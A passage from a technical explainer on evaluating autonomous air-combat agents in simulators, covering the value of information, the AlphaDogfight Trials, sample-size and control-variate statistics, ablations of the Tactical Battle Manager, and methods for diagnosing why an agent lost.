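The bound compares the best agent for one simulator with the best agent for the other, but a tester usually runs one fixed agent in both. Extra information can make a fixed agent worse. For example, suppose a policy turns away whenever it detects an enemy missile. With a short-range missile warning sensor, it reacts only to missiles that threaten it. With full information, it also runs from missiles fired from too far away to reach it, and may never attack. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point out that statistician David Blackwell's classic theorem on the value of information applies to a rational decision-maker facing nature. It may fail when the decision-maker has limited rationality or when there are other players.

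More information can hurt an agent because other players respond to what it knows. Bertschinger and colleagues give the example of two competing manufacturers whose production costs nothing and whose price is 1 minus their total output. If they choose their output at the same time, each earns 1/9. If the second sees the first one's choice before making its own, the first produces more, the second has to cut back, and the second one's profit falls to 1/16. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a game in which cheap information about the opponent's move hurts the player who gets it, because the opponent switches to a safer strategy. An enemy might likewise keep its aircraft on the ground if it knows that the opposing air force can see everything.

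*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022) proves that extra information cannot hurt a team if one side's gain is always the other's loss and both sides play optimally. It is not enough to argue that the team could ignore the extra information, because the opponent's behaviour changes too. The paper also gives an example outside these conditions, in which two teams choose numbers and their losses depend on a hidden number. Each team loses 1/6 on average if nobody knows the hidden number, and 2 if everybody knows it.

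A dogfight scored only by wins and losses fits the theorem's first condition, but one in which the two sides would rather both escape than both die does not. Trained agents and human pilots are also unlikely to play optimally. The theorem is about giving information to one side, while simulators often give it to both, which could help either. Against an opponent that adapts, a win rate with full information is therefore not a reliable upper bound on the win rate with real sensors.

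### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known test of an air combat agent, DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, gave the agent full information. The trials were a first step towards Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme to build pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft. DARPA chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest was a firm of four people, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

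The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the arena by combining JSBSim with its own software, and also supplied practice opponents. DeMay and colleagues, who worked on the trials at APL, describe opponents ranging from "Zombie", which flew straight and level, to an agent that learned by self-play. In APL's version of self-play, the newest agent fights stored copies of earlier ones and meets the stronger copies more often. When it wins often enough, training continues with a copy of it added to the store.

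Heron trained its agent against a league of 102 other agents that differed in their rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the training took about five weeks and at least 4 billion training examples. Lockheed Martin combined self-play with 30 other opponents.

At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled just to fly. By the second, in January 2020, pilots thought the agents' flying looked a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres, according to Daniel Javorsek, the DARPA programme manager. The finals ran online from 18 to 20 August 2020. The teams fought APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second. The best four went on to a knockout with 20 fights per match, all from neutral starting positions. In the semi-finals, Heron beat Aurora 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed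 Martin 16 to 4 in the final.

Heron's agent then fought "Banger", an F-16 instructor pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, and won 5–0. Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

Pope and colleagues explain how their Lockheed Martin team lost the final to Heron. In most fights their agent did not survive the first head-on exchange, though Heron's agent often came out of it with little health left. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7 per cent more shots, but from farther away, where each did less damage, and it tended to break off inside 800 feet. Pope and colleagues suspect this came from training with ten times the normal health, which made a good position worth more than an immediate hit. The team had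 also left the opponent's health out of the agent's inputs, although the simulator supplied it, and they believe this taught the agent to let nearly beaten opponents go.

### What survives the caveat about perfect information

The organisers were open about the limits of the result. DeMay and colleagues write that the top agents beat expert pilots "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Javorsek, quoted by DARPA, said the AI had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment". According to C4ISRNET, the event's expert commentators noted that perfect information is never available in the field.

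This caveat matters because Heron won by aiming. According to C4ISRNET, Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the trials for DARPA, said that Heron's agent often made the basic error of turning away from the enemy towards where it expected the enemy to go. It recovered partly because of its "superior aiming ability". Aviation Week attributes part of that ability to perfect information, which let the agent exploit its precise control of the aircraft.

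By a rough calculation, the simulated gun's cone reached only about 52 feet to either side of the line of aim at the gun's maximum range of 3,000 feet, and about 17 feet at 1,000. An agent that had the opponent's position wrong by more than this could point its nose exactly where it intended and still miss. Delay would matter too, because an aircraft crossing at 700 feet per second covers 52 feet in less than a tenth of a second.

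The pilot had unrealistic help too. APL designed his virtual reality display to match the information the agent received. An arrow pointed to the opponent when it was out of view, and the display flashed red when he was under fire. But he had to take all this in by eye, while the agent received exact numbers. The 5–0 score does not show how the match would have gone if neither side had had this help. The upper bound does not show it either, because Banger adapted during the match, changing tactics for the last fight. The rules did not allow the agents to learn during the event.

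Some conclusions hold regardless. Reinforcement learning produced agents that could control a detailed model of an F-16 through a whole dogfight. To do this, they mainly needed to know the state of their own aircraft, which a real fighter's instruments measure well. An agent with exact information can also outshoot an expert pilot under these gun rules, since two separately developed agents did so without losing a fight.

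The trials provide no evidence that the agents could find an opponent, track one through a noisy sensor or win after losing sight of it. The finalists might also rank differently outside the arena. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent could generally gain and keep the better position whenever it survived the first exchange. If sensor errors made head-on shots less reliable, more fights would continue past that exchange, and the agent might come out ahead, just as the scouting planner does once the patrol is hidden. Pope and colleagues listed imperfect information among the first things to add to the simulator before moving to real aircraft. Javorsek was cautious for a broader reason, telling Fortune (2020) that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone". DARPA's follow-on programme later flew such agents in a modified F-16.

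## Deciding how many runs to make and on which simulator

A detailed simulator takes longer to run each fight, and a stochastic one must run more fights before the average settles. Total computing time is the time per run multiplied by the number of runs. Once a tester has added random radar errors and missiles that sometimes miss, each run may take 20 minutes and a comparison may require thousands of runs. The tester then has to work out how many runs are needed to support the claim and whether a faster simulator can supply some of the evidence.

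### The arithmetic of certainty

If an agent wins a proportion p of n independent runs, the 95 per cent interval around its measured win rate extends about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

to either side. At a 60 per cent win rate, 200 runs give about 7 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 67 per cent. Halving the interval takes four times as many runs, and narrowing it to one point either way takes about 9,200.

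Comparing two agents takes more runs because both win rates are uncertain. The number needed for each agent is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference that does not exist. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80 per cent. The table shows the total running time when each run lasts 20 minutes in real time.

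| True win rates | Runs for each agent | Hours for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 78 | 26 |
| 60% and 70% | 353 | 118 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 490 |
| 60% and 62% | 9,330 | 3,110 |

Telling 60 from 65 per cent would therefore take one computer about 41 days, counting both agents. Before they start, testers should decide the smallest difference that matters and fix the number of runs. If they check after every batch and stop as soon as one agent looks better, they will wrongly declare a winner too often.

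Small samples can look more convincing than they are. Heron's agent beat the human pilot 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight Trials, but if the five fights were independent, a 95 per cent interval for its true win rate runs from 48 to 100 per cent. This interval comes from the exact binomial calculation, because the square-root formula gives a perfect score an interval of zero width. Heron's 16–4 win over Lockheed Martin in the final gives an interval from 56 to 94 per cent.

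A large sample reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. Strand and colleagues trained an agent to fly as a wingman and tested it in 9,000 ten-minute episodes. It got within 250 metres of its assigned position in 7,597 of them, or 84.4 per cent, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. But their simulator, SACS, leaves out gravity and air pressure, so the margin of error doesn't show how much the success rate would change in a real aircraft.

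### Giving both agents the same luck

The figure of 1,470 runs is for agents tested on separately drawn random scenarios, where one agent may do better because it got easier ones. If both agents start from the same positions with the same random seeds, a hard scenario counts against both, and the tester can compare them scenario by scenario.

Only the scenarios in which one agent wins and the other loses help to separate them. Let d be the proportion of such scenarios. The number needed is then

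n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²]/(p₁ − p₂)².

When two agents that win 60 and 65 per cent of the time run on unrelated scenarios, their results differ in 47 per cent of pairs, and the test needs the 1,470 runs per agent calculated earlier, which take 490 hours. With common seeds, their results might differ in only 15 per cent of pairs, if the better agent alone wins 10 per cent of the scenarios and the weaker one alone wins 5 per cent. The test then needs about 460 scenarios, or 155 hours for each agent.

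Starting both runs with the same seed may not give the two agents the same luck, because many programs take all their random numbers from a single sequence. If one agent fires ten seconds before the other, the number that determines a missile hit in one run may determine a radar error in the other. A separate sequence for each source of chance is better, so that, for instance, each agent's third missile gets the same random number.

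A trial of about 50 scenarios will show whether common seeds are helping. If the agents' results differ about as often as they would in unrelated scenarios, the runs have probably stopped using the same random numbers for the same events. Common seeds can even increase the number of runs needed when the agents have opposite strengths. If one wins mainly from high starting positions and the other mainly from low ones, their results will differ more often than they would in unrelated scenarios.

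### When training is part of the claim

A tester who wants to claim that one training method is better than another has to repeat the training as well as the test fights, because even thousands of fights with one trained policy measure only that policy. Strand's team found that, with the same settings, about half of their training runs produced a capable wingman, while in the rest the wingman seemed to have learned nothing. They suspected that the cause was random differences in the initial network, the starting positions and the choice of actions.

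The failure rate was not measured exactly. Estimating a rate near one half to within 10 percentage points either way would take about 96 training runs. The run described in detail took 4 hours and 18 minutes to reach its best performance, so 96 such runs would take about 410 hours one after another. A tester could save time by abandoning most of the failing runs after little more than half an hour, because the successful runs began to improve after about 250 of the 2,200 updates they needed.

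### The demand for faster runs

In those 4 hours and 18 minutes, SACS simulated 1,290 hours of flight, which is about 300 times real time. At that speed, the 490 hours of fights would take about 98 minutes. SACS is this fast because it replaces much of the physics with limits on how hard an aircraft can accelerate and turn.

A simulator can be slow for reasons unrelated to physics. Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation* describes work with JCATS, a combat simulation whose interactive mode is slowed by design so that people can keep up. Its batch mode runs at full speed but follows scripted plans, so a learning agent cannot change its actions during the fight. The developers used JCATS's client-server design to combine full speed with live control. They also built a simple grid-world substitute that generates data 300 times faster than JCATS, and used it to settle design questions first.

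Speed matters most for training. According to DARPA's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023), training advanced autonomy in defence simulators such as AFSIM takes millions of episodes and can last months or years. On one computer, a million 20-minute episodes would take about 38 years in real time, or about 46 days at 300 times real time.

RAND, a US research institute, ran into this problem when it applied machine learning to air mission planning. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues connected learning algorithms to AFSIM and trained agents on highly simplified missions against surface-to-air missile sites. The agents learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft exploiting the effects of a jammer or decoy on a missile site. But the team could not say how much computing a realistic mission would need, with dozens of aircraft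 against dozens of sites. Real missions could not supply the data instead, because air forces have flown very few of them and nearly all succeeded. The team recommended tuning simulations to balance speed against accuracy. A later RAND report, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, compares AI with traditional operations research for the same kind of planning, and gives the value of a quick turnaround as one reason for the interest in AI.

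The US Air Force now wants much higher speeds. In November 2025 it asked companies for ideas for WarMatrix, a cloud-based "digital sandbox" for wargames. Military Times' *US Air Force wants AI to power high speed wargaming* (2025) reports that the service was struggling to answer critical questions about capabilities and courses of action with its disconnected, outdated tools. The request specifies speeds of up to 10,000 times real time, which would cut the 490 hours to three minutes.

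Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* describes the target differently, as up to 10,000 simulations for every decision. That is a sample size rather than a speed, and it would be enough to measure a 60 per cent win rate to within about one percentage point. Losey reports that the request also calls for AI agents to represent "every entity", which adds to the computing load. Air Combat Command has since described a wargame, GE 26, in which participants used WarMatrix to complete more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time. This shows that the system works in a large exercise, but a handful of moves is far short of the thousands of repeated runs that a statistical comparison needs.

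### Using cheap runs to correct an expensive average

A tester with a slow, detailed simulator and a fast, simple one can use the simple one as a control variate, which is safer than pooling the results. The simple simulator's runs then serve only to estimate how far chance raised or lowered the average of the detailed runs. A pooled average would mostly repeat the simple simulator's errors, because that simulator would supply nearly all the runs.

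The tester runs the same n scenarios on both simulators and a much larger number, N, on the cheap one. The corrected estimate is

D(n) − c × [C(n) − C(N)],

where D(n) is the detailed simulator's average, C(n) is the cheap simulator's average over the same scenarios, C(N) is its average over the large sample, and c sets the size of the correction.

For example, suppose an agent wins 124 of 200 scenarios (62 per cent) in the detailed simulator. In the simpler one, it wins 128 of the same 200 (64 per cent) but only 60 per cent of 20,000 scenarios, so the 200 were evidently a little easier than usual. With c = 0.9, the corrected estimate is 62 − 0.9 × (64 − 60) = 58.4 per cent.

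The cheap simulator does not have to be right about the win rate. If it gave every agent 20 points too many, the error would appear in both C(n) and C(N) and cancel. What matters is ρ, the correlation between the two simulators' results across scenarios. The best value of c is ρ times the standard deviation of the detailed results divided by that of the cheap ones. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the standard proof that the correction introduces no bias and that, with the best c and a known average for the cheap simulator, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its former value. (In practice, testers estimate c. If they do so from the same runs, they introduce a small bias, which a separate trial avoids.)

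The table gives the value of 200 paired runs when the number of medium-fidelity runs is very large. It also shows how often the two simulators must produce the same winner, assuming that the agent wins 60 per cent of runs in each.

| Correlation | Scenarios with the same result in both | Detailed runs that 200 pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 1,050 |
| 0.6 | 81% | 310 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 220 |
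| 0 | 52% | 200 |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the less detailed runs take. If they are 300 times faster than the detailed runs, 20,000 of them take about 22 hours, and the 200 detailed runs take 67. At a correlation of 0.9, those 89 hours give as much certainty as about 1,010 detailed runs, which would take 337 hours. At a correlation of 0.3, the 22 hours of less detailed runs add only as much certainty as about 20 more detailed runs, which would take less than 7 hours.

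### Why the correlation may be low

The correlation between results on the two simulators can be weak because the medium-fidelity simulator leaves out whatever decides the fight. If the aircraft that detects the other first wins most high-fidelity fights, a simulator that lets both aircraft see each other from the start will not predict which scenarios the agent loses. The correlation also disappears if the agent wins every medium-fidelity run, perhaps by exploiting a flaw, because identical results cannot distinguish the scenarios it will lose from those it will win.

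Chance is a less obvious cause of weak correlation, and can undermine the method even when the less detailed simulator gives exactly the right odds of winning. Suppose the agent wins 90 per cent of the time in easy scenarios and 30 per cent in hard ones, and half the scenarios are of each kind. If the two simulators make their random draws independently, their results will match on which scenarios are hard but not on which missiles miss. The correlation between single wins and losses is then only 0.375, and 200 pairs of runs give an estimate about as precise as 233 detailed runs would.

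One remedy is to use the same random draws in both simulators, for example by giving them common seeds. If the programs are too different for that, the tester can repeat each of the 200 scenarios many times on the less detailed simulator and use its average for each. In the example, averaging raises the correlation to about 0.61 and makes the 200 detailed runs as informative as about 320 would be alone. Long fights remain difficult, because a small early difference in motion can put the two aircraft in different positions by the time either fires.

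It therefore makes sense to estimate the correlation from a few dozen pairs before running the rest. The estimate will be rough, but it should be enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.3.

### The same correction in training

Liu and colleagues applied this principle to training. A policy gradient method makes a batch of runs, uses them to estimate which small change in the policy would raise its score, makes that change and repeats. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy and much of the training is wasted. The team used a large batch of runs that took less compute to correct the estimate from a small batch of detailed runs.

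To make the paired runs similar, they started both from the same state and used the same random numbers to choose the policy's actions. They let the randomness within each simulator vary independently, since users often cannot control it. The less detailed simulator has to be able to start from any state the more detailed one supplies. The team left out one standard test robot because they could not reliably reset the contact forces on its body. A tester pairing two combat simulators should check early for similar obstacles.

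The researchers tested the method on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The original physics served as the low-fidelity simulator, and versions with gravity or friction multiplied by 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 2 or 5 stood in for the high-fidelity one. Each policy update used 100 samples from the high-fidelity version and up to 100 times as many from the low-fidelity one. The researchers repeated the training with 20 random seeds in each of the 15 main settings.

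The corrected method did significantly better than training on the high-fidelity samples alone in all eight settings where Hopper's gravity or Walker2d's friction was multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 2. No competing method did so in all eight. When the team multiplied Hopper's gravity by 5, the correlation fell almost to zero and the advantage disappeared, as the formula predicts.

HalfCheetah was harder, and training on low-fidelity data alone did significantly worse than training on the few high-fidelity samples. The corrected method made little difference at factors from 0.5 to 2, and at 5 its training became unstable towards the end. Liu's team suspect that errors in the estimate of c were the cause. Across the 15 settings, the corrected method's median final score fell below half that of high-fidelity training once, compared with five times for training on low-fidelity data alone.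 A competing method called PAR also fell that far only once and sometimes scored higher, notably on HalfCheetah, but it needed separate tuning for each task.

The correction still worked on Hopper when the researchers reversed the sign of the lower-fidelity simulator's reward, even though an agent trained only on those rewards learned to end each run as soon as possible. It worked because the formula depends on the square of the correlation, ρ², so a strong negative correlation is as useful as an equally strong positive one.

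The method helps most when high-fidelity runs are scarce. In one Hopper setting, the gains were large with 100 or 200 high-fidelity samples per update and mostly disappeared above 500. The experiments were also easier than a military application would be, because the paired simulators were the same program with one constant changed, whereas AFSIM and a logic-based stand-in for it differ in many ways. DARPA's TIAMAT programme, which supports research on moving autonomy from simple simulators to the real world, helped fund the work, but the team had not yet tried the method on a real robot.

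### Speed inside a planning agent

The faster runs discussed so far helped the tester or the training algorithm, but a planning agent also runs simulations in its internal model. Tallavajhula, Kim and colleagues (2019) measured how much extra simulation speed helped a planner for a truck-unloading robot in *Task-Informed Fidelity Management for Speeding Up Robotics Simulation*.

The robot picks up packets with an arm carrying 45 suction plungers or sweeps them up with a scoop. It cannot observe a packet's weight or friction, so the planner has to simulate each action on many sampled possibilities. Planning time is proportional to the product of the time to simulate one action, the number of samples, the number of possible actions and the number of rounds of search. Cutting the time per simulation to a third lets the planner examine three times as many samples in the same period.

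The researchers saved time by changing the level of detail during the run. They fully modelled the plungers only while the arm was picking, and each packet only while it was near the robot, freezing the others in place. At regular intervals, the program returned every packet to full detail so that no physically impossible stack could remain standing.

They tried three sizes of detailed zone in trucks holding 491, 1,007 and 539 packets, and repeated each experiment 50 times because the results varied so much by chance. The simulation ran up to three times faster than the fully detailed one. In the 491-packet truck, the error in the unloading rate grew as the zone shrank. In the other two trucks, the rate stayed within 10 per cent of the fully detailed result at every zone size.

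The team then gave the planner five hours with the fully detailed simulator and five hours with the adaptive one, using the largest zone and the 491-packet truck. With the adaptive simulator, the planner searched more of the possibilities and found a strategy that unloaded packets about 1.5 times as fast. The team compared the strategies in the fully detailed simulator, so the simplified physics does not explain the improvement, but the result comes from only one truck.

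In a related experiment, a program was trained to choose between picking and sweeping. After an hour of training, it chose correctly 68 per cent of the time with the adaptive simulator and 59 per cent with the detailed one. It needed two hours with the detailed simulator to reach 70 per cent.

An air combat planner could save time in the same way by modelling a missile's guidance in detail only when the missile is close enough to matter. But distance is a less reliable guide to what matters in the air than it is for a truck, because an aircraft 150 kilometres away can change a fight by passing on a radar track. A wider search also gives the planner more chances to choose a plan that looks good only because of errors in its model, so testers should score the chosen plans in the detailed simulator, as Tallavajhula's team did. They should also record how many plans the agent examined, or they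 may blame its decision rule for a failure that more computing time would have prevented.

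## Finding out whether a failure comes from the agent's design

A win rate shows how often an agent fails but gives the agent's designers little idea of what to fix. Suppose an agent fires at an enemy fighter from 40 kilometres, misses, and is shot down when the enemy fires back. At least seven things could have caused the loss, and testing for them requires different reruns.

| Possible cause | What happened in this fight | Rerun that would help to reveal it |
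|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | The agent's scoring rule rewards early shots, even poor ones | Put the best known player in the same position |
| Wrong internal model | The agent's internal model overestimated the missile's range | Let the agent plan with the test simulator |
| Missing information | The enemy had already begun to turn away, unseen by radar | Reveal the hidden information |
| Bad luck | The shot hits 80 per cent of the time but missed in this run | Keep the starting position and change the random seed |
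| Too little computing time | The agent found a better plan two seconds too late | Stop the clock while the agent computes |
| Simulator or interface fault | The command to fire reached the simulator late | Replay with the same seed, then try another simulator |
| Unwinnable scenario | The enemy started higher and had a longer-ranged missile | Put the best known player in the same position |

Faulty reasoning and a wrong internal model are easy to confuse because both lead the agent to pick a bad plan. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the model, which predicts what will happen, from the planner, which uses those predictions to choose actions. A tester can therefore replace one and keep the other.

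### Why failures are clearer in a simple simulator

If a simple simulator gives the agent full information, has no randomness and pauses while the agent computes, a loss cannot be due to a hidden aircraft, bad luck or a late decision. If the agent also uses a copy of that simulator as its internal model, its predictions are exact. The remaining possible causes are the agent's reasoning, the size of its search, an interface fault and a starting position from which it could not win.

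Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found a design fault in this way. Their planner controlled a simulated robot arm on 16 tasks. It compared many five-step action sequences and chose the one that came closest to a target. When they replaced its learned internal model with the real simulator, the planner succeeded 92 per cent of the time with targets five steps away but only 41 per cent with targets 20 steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time at the longer distance, so better predictions would have made almost no difference there. The researchers attribute the failures to the scoring rule. An arm may have to move away from its target to get into position for a grasp, and a planner that rewards closeness over five steps will reject that detour. An air combat planner that rewarded closeness to the enemy might reject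 a flanking route for the same reason.

Testers can also look for agents that fail when the task gets easier. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method that reports a bug if a policy solves a problem but fails a relaxed version of it. For instance, an agent that beats an enemy armed with a long-range missile should not lose to the same enemy armed with a shorter-range one.

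Success in a simple simulator is weaker evidence. An agent that never searches for hidden aircraft, never fires a second missile and takes ten seconds over each decision could win every fight in a simulator where none of this matters.

A simple simulator can also cause failures, as SCaRE did when it put a fighter into spins that the real aircraft would probably never enter. Testers should rule out the simulator as the cause before they attribute a failure to the agent.

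### The Tactical Battle Manager

The Tactical Battle Manager, a planning agent for combat beyond visual range, went through a detailed test in 2017. Each copy of the agent flies one uncrewed aircraft. It starts with a briefing, which may be wrong about the enemy, and then receives the positions and speeds of whatever its own sensors and its teammates' detect. Five components run in parallel:

- The goal manager decides what to aim for, such as attacking a particular aircraft or staying safe, using rules from human experts.
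- The behaviour recogniser uses each aircraft's angle, speed and altitude to judge whether it is attacking or evading, and whom it is targeting.
- The predictor runs the internal model to forecast the fight, assuming that everyone continues with their current plan.
- The planner takes expert-written templates, such as "fly on a heading, turn towards a target, fire", and fills in the headings and targets. It simulates each candidate plan once and picks the one whose outcome best matches the goal.
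- Seven discrepancy detectors watch for surprises, including an incoming missile, an enemy that changes its plan and a fight that departs from the forecast.

The test world was AFSIM, with aircraft based on the F-16 and sensors of limited range. The internal model was a lightweight version of AFSIM that could simulate a whole plan in a fraction of a second. It replaced the flight physics with simple functions, assumed full observability and updated the sensors once a second instead of ten times. If two aircraft approach head-on at 300 metres per second each, they close by 600 metres between updates in the internal model and by 60 metres in the test world. The internal model also simplified the enemy by assuming that an attacker flies towards its target and shoots, and that an evader flies away.

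The developers pitted teams of four aircraft against each other, starting them 45 nautical miles apart. They created 100 scenarios by randomly shifting each aircraft's starting position by up to 4 nautical miles north or south and up to 4 east or west. The teams fought each scenario twice, swapping positions the second time, so that neither gained from a better start. Each of the 200 runs ended when one team had lost all its aircraft or after 20 minutes.

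The first opponent was a scripted agent controlled by a behaviour tree that former pilots had helped to design. The Tactical Battle Manager won 165 runs and lost 5, with 30 draws. It destroyed 756 of a possible 800 aircraft and lost 224. The developers suspect that the script could not cover every unexpected event in such fights.

### What the ablations showed

The full agent then fought versions of itself with simplified components. The developers simplified components rather than removing them so that every version could still carry out a complete fight.

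| Component simplified | What the simplified version did | Full agent's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal manager | Considered only the nearest enemy as a target | 118–54 |
| Planner | Flew straight at targets and never flanked them | 106–67 |
| Predictor | Used random numbers to forecast how well the goals would be met | 112–50 |
| Behaviour recogniser | Stopped working after 15 seconds | 99–63 |
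| Discrepancy detectors | Detected only incoming missiles | 124–53 |
| All five | All of the above | 127–50 |

The full agent's advantage was statistically significant every time, and the developers concluded that it needs all five components to perform at its best. But the results do not show how much each component contributes to that advantage. Simplifying all five reduced the agent's wins about as much as simplifying only the detectors. The difference was three wins in 200 runs, which is well within chance.

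The five simplifications did not worsen the odds independently. If they had, multiplying the win-to-loss ratios for each one alone would predict about 28 wins per loss against the version with all five components simplified. The actual ratio was about 2.5.

A likely reason is that the components depend on one another. The goal manager changes goals largely in response to the detectors' alerts. With six of the seven detectors off, it has little to respond to, so simplifying it as well reduces performance little further. An ablation measures what a component contributes while the others are working. Starting from the fully simplified agent and restoring one component at a time could produce quite different figures.

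The simplifications also differed in severity. Random forecasts are sometimes worse than no forecast, while a behaviour recogniser that works for only 15 seconds may still identify the enemy's opening plan correctly. The table therefore doesn't show which components matter most.

The version with all five parts simplified still beat the scripted agent, by 133 wins to 23. It had lost most of its ability to detect surprises, so the developers' explanation for the 165–5 result can account for only part of the advantage. Testing plans in a simulator may account for much of the rest, but every version did this, so comparing them can't show how much it contributed.

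### Why the 5 losses remain unexplained

The Tactical Battle Manager might have lost to the script because it reasoned badly or because its internal model was wrong. The developers could have separated these causes by using the lightweight AFSIM as the test world, which would have removed most of the mismatch between the model and that world, or by giving the agent the full AFSIM to plan with. They did neither. Their ablation of the predictor made the forecasts worse, so it cannot show how many losses a better forecast would have prevented.

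The developers tried state-of-the-art algorithms for some components. These often did better at their own subtask but took so long that the agent as a whole performed worse. Simple, fast methods won more fights. A simulator that paused while the agent computed would have hidden the effect of this delay and might have led the developers to choose the slower algorithms.

### Repeating the same fight

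A tester can start diagnosing a lost run by replaying it from the same position with the same random seed. If the outcome changes, something outside the tester's control is adding randomness, possibly the simulator, the connection to the agent or the agent's hardware. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that several widely used simulators are significantly non-deterministic, although a fixed seed should in theory make them repeatable. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found this in the driving simulator CARLA, where collisions and heavy load on the computer increased the variation.

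Once the replay works, the tester reruns the fight from the same starting position with different seeds. An agent that wins 45 of 50 reruns was probably unlucky in the original fight, while one that loses 45 has a problem that chance does not explain.

A fault that repeats perfectly can still come from the simulator, and a second simulator can expose it. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems in three driving simulators. On average, only 47 per cent of the failures they found by searching in a single simulator also occurred in the others. They list simulator bugs and poor synchronisation among the possible causes of the disagreements. They treat a failure as a true defect if it occurs in all three simulators, but this is an assumption. Three simulators with the same simplification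 can all be wrong, and a failure that occurs in only one may well be real if, for example, only that simulator models radar jamming.

### Revealing information and stopping the clock

Next, the tester gives the agent the hidden information and runs the scenario again. If the agent now wins, missing information contributed to the loss. If it still loses, the evidence is less clear, because extra information can make a fixed agent perform worse.

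Pausing the simulation while the agent decides shows whether its decisions came too late. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of pausing on general-purpose AI models, using 50 web and game tasks. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70 per cent of the tasks when the world paused while they computed, but 14 and 24 per cent respectively when it kept moving. When the world paused, more reasoning helped all six models compared, but it had mixed effects when the world did not pause. Combat agents are usually much faster than these models, so the figures show only how large the effect can be.

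Many simulators pause by default. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, warn that this can systematically overestimate slow planners. Their remedy is to advance the simulator after each decision by

F = ⌈t × f⌉

frames, where t is the computing time in seconds, f is the number of frames per second, and the brackets mean rounding up. An agent that takes 1.25 seconds in a simulator with 10 frames per second therefore loses 13 frames.

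This kind of conversion can miss delays elsewhere in the computer. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play a shooting game by imitating a scripted teacher. The model typically needed about 2 milliseconds per decision, and converting that time into frames predicted almost no loss, but its hit accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points in real time.

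To find out why the player did worse than its teacher, Shin and colleagues made the teacher wait for the player's server before each decision. On a Windows computer, waiting made the teacher do 6.5 to 8.7 points worse. The player did a further 6.3 to 8.6 points worse than the delayed teacher because its decisions were poorer. On a Linux computer, waiting no longer made the teacher do worse, but the player's poorer decisions still left it 5.6 points behind. A tester should therefore measure delays on the computer that will fly the aircraft, or a very similar one.

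An agent with too little computing time may also answer on time but examine too few plans. Pausing the simulation does not help if the agent still stops after 300 plans, so the tester should also rerun the fight with a larger search.

### Giving the planner a perfect internal model

To test for model mismatch, the tester replaces the agent's internal model with the test simulator itself. In *Modeling What Changes* (2026), a planner had to push an object to a goal. It solved every episode when it used the true simulator as its internal model, and none when it used either of two learned models. A scripted controller solved 95 per cent, so the task was clearly solvable. One of the learned models predicted that objects would move 5 to 10 centimetres without anything touching them.

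*IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same change on two other tasks, where it helped far less. Perfect predictions raised success from 66.2 to 76.8 per cent when the planner had to move a block, and lowered it from 87.7 to 85.5 per cent when it had to pass through a doorway. The remaining failures were mostly due to search. In 127 of the 139 failures with the block and 86 of the 87 at the doorway, none of the plans in either recorded planning round would have reached the goal.

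It is tempting to skip this rerun and look for model errors in the agent's logs. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that the logs may not contain the answer. Suppose an internal model wrongly predicts that a flanking attack never works. The agent imagines ten flanking attacks, sees ten failures and attacks from the front, which also fails. Its logs are the same whether flanking would really work half the time or one time in ten. With a perfect model, the agent flanks if at least one of its ten imagined attacks succeeds, so if flanking works with probability p, its success rate rises from 0 to

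p × [1 − (1 − p)¹⁰].

This is about 50 per cent if flanking works half the time, but 6.5 per cent if it works one time in ten. The tester has to make the swap to find out which is the case.

In a combat simulator, the swap can easily give the agent more than accurate physics. It needs some precautions:

- The internal copy should use different random seeds from the test, or the agent will know which missiles will miss.
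- It should start from the agent's estimate of the situation. If it starts from the true state, it also reveals hidden aircraft.
- The tester should first pair the accurate physics with the agent's own guess about the enemy, and only then add the enemy's real decision rules. No aircraft will have those rules in a war.

### Plans the agent missed and plans it misjudged

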